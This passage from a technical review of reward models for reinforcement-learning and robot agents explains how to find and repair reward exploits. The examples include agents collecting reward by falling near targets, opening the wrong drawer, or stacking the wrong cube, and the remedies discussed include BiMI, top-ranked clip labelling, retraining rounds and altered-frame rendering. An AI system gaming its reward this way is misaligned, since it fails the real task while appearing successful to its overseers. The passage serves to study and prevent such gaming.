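Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by replacing the model with simulated rewards computed from the game's internal state. One version left out x% of the subgoal rewards. Another rewarded every subgoal but added a small, one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives reduced final performance more. The comparison is not quite even, because x% of a map can contain far more places than x% of a list of subgoals.

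A second experiment, in Montezuma's Revenge, gives clearer evidence. All four agents in the table received a novelty reward called RND, and three also received a simulated reward for following instructions. The middle column shows how much reward each agent collected during training, so an agent that learns faster gets a higher number.

| Simulated reward | Area under the reward curve | Reached the exit |
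|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Subgoals rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The first row is equivalent to a reward model that misses every success, and it did far better than either model with false positives. In the third row, an agent could earn a small reward by falling off a cliff close enough to a target. In the last row, agents kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, which was to walk left to the door, without having the key that opens it. They could still have earned the maximum reward by completing every subgoal, but most never did.

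Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which treats the score as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from its current state. A bound on the resulting loss has two parts: how much the estimate underrates states along the best policy's path, and how much it overrates states along the agent's own path. If the estimate is never too high, the second part disappears. If it is too high somewhere, the agent may move towards the overrated states and meet more of them, which makes the second part hard to limit. Because the argument compares upper bounds on the harm rather than the harm itself, it is more useful as an explanation of the experiments than as proof of a general rule.

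The researchers add that very sparse rewards and long sequences of steps may have made the damage worse. Rewarding a partly correct attempt can help an agent explore when the task is short.

### Paying only once

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a reward called BiMI, which pays for an instruction only once, and only when the score passes a high threshold:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\hat s \ge \hat q] - p,\; 0\big).$$

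Here $\hat s$ is the similarity score. The threshold $\hat q$ is low enough for about 90% of correct pairs in a calibration set to pass. The last term, $p$, is how often the score passed the threshold for that instruction during the previous round of training, so the reward is smaller for instructions that passed often.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
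| Pixl2R, paid once ($p = 0$) | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, paid once ($p = 0$) | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The largest gains were in Minigrid, where the original reward was noisiest. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI helped much more when combined with the novelty reward, which gave the agent something to pursue between BiMI's less frequent rewards. In Crafter, giving the reward only once helped slightly, but subtracting $p$ lowered the score, because it reduces the reward for frequent events and agents there have to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive. None of these Crafter agents came close to the 16.8 that agents without any added reward scored.

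The threshold limits how many real successes the reward misses, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many failures pass. That number depends on how failures score, and the calibration set contains no failures.

### Looking at the top of the ranking

Training pushes an agent towards whatever scores highest, so a simple way to look for exploits is to sort the recorded clips by score and label the top 50.

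Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips of successes and 9,000 of failures. The failures' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and the successes' scores with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.921, and about 49 of the 50 highest-scoring clips are successes.

Now replace 50 of the failures with clips of an exploit, such as an arm parked in front of an open drawer. These score around 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUROC becomes a weighted average over the two kinds of failure,

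$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,A_{\text{exploit}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{50}{9{,}000},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC against that kind of failure alone. $A_{\text{exploit}}$ is practically 0 and $A_{\text{other}}$ is still 0.921, so the AUROC drops only to 0.916. The drop is about the size of the figure's standard error. Yet about 49 of the top 50 clips are now failures.

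Labelling 50 random clips would probably have missed the problem, since such a sample has a 78% chance of containing no exploits.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores. They ranked 20,992 episodes of the drawer task by Robometer score, and the AUROC was 0.813. The episodes came from a starting policy and from checkpoints of ten training runs.

| Episodes, by Robometer score | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures | Other failures |
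|---|---|---|---|
| Top 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Top 64 | 23 | 41 | 0 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 156 | 0 |
| All 20,992 | 6,340 | 3,636 | 11,016 |

Wrong-drawer failures were 17% of all episodes but 61% of the top 256. None of the clumsy failures that kept the AUROC high reached the top 256.

A reward with only five grades may give thousands of clips the top grade, which leaves those clips unranked. The researcher can label a random sample of them, or rank them by their average grade, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each grade. Near-identical clips from one policy can also fill the top places, and the researcher may then miss a second exploit ranked just below. Grouping similar clips and labeling a few from each group helps prevent this.

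### Training, labelling and testing again

To search for errors beyond the recorded clips, the researcher can train an agent on the reward, label its highest-scoring rollouts, add them to the test set and measure the reward again. If the researcher then repairs the reward, they should train a new agent on the repaired version, because the old agent's exploits may no longer score highly while others still do.

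The researcher should also label a random sample of the new rollouts, because the highest-scoring ones show which behavior earns a high reward but not how common that behavior is. It is also best to report each round separately, because an AUROC over a growing mixture of old and new clips depends on how many of each it contains.

Few published evaluations of robot rewards include the whole procedure. Luo and colleagues come closest, using the simulator's state to label outcomes. After training with Robometer as the reward, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 40% of the time, compared with about 37% before training. Training had therefore produced more of a failure that Robometer already overrated, without making Robometer worse at telling the two apart.

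They also trained agents on LIV, a contrastive reward, in a task where a robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block and leave another cube alone. They again restricted training to a choice among 24 fixed noise inputs. When the other cube was blue, the average similarity score rose slightly in all four runs, from about −0.170 to −0.163. Over the 256 test episodes, successes fell from 81 to 16, while episodes in which the robot stacked the blue cube rose from 72 to 177. Agents trained on true success reached 226 successes, but their similarity score fell to about −0.177, so LIV gave the wrong behaviour a higher score than the right one. In the other LIV runs and conditions, including a nearly red distractor and the drawer task, they found no clear increase in wrong-object failures.

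Failures found this way can help repair a reward. Luo and colleagues fitted a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer episodes, 288 of which came from earlier rounds of training, and multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's probability of success. Starting from the same policy, agents trained on the product improved their success rate by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. When the researchers ranked all 20,992 episodes by the product, the top 64 were all successes. But agents trained on the classifier alone gained 15.8 points, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the labels were available.

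Another repair uses an altered video and needs no labels. After each episode, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it, because the drawer appears in its original position. In one version of the stacking task, training on Robometer had raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. With the altered frames, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. Cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not help either, since successful robots also nudge the other drawers. The method requires a simulator and removes only exploits that involve moving the wrong object, so the robot's arm could still block the camera in the altered frames.

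Correcting for false positives can also make a model reject real successes. In their search for better instructions, Gumbsch and colleagues weighted avoiding a false positive 100 times as heavily as recognising a success. An instruction that makes the model reject everything then scores almost perfectly, and once the search found such an instruction, it rarely moved on to a better one. They therefore ran the search from several starting points and kept the best result. Each new test set should include new successes as well as failures, because a model that rejects everything would make no errors on failures alone.

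### What a clean result leaves open

A single rollout in which a trained agent earns a high reward but fails the task proves that an exploit exists. A high score on an altered video-text pair is weaker evidence, because it proves that the reward model makes an error, but the agent may be unable to produce such footage. For example, a reversed video of water being poured from a jug may score well, but no robot can make water flow back up into the jug.

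None of these tests can prove that a reward has no exploit. Altered pairs cover only the changes somebody thought of, and checking the top of a ranking covers only the clips in the collection. Repeated training searches more widely, but it still only samples the possible runs. If none of ten independent training runs finds an exploit, the share of runs that would find one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If there are only three runs and none finds an exploit, it could be as high as 63%. These limits apply only to the same task, algorithm and length of training, and only to exploits that the person or program labelling the rollouts can recognise as failures.
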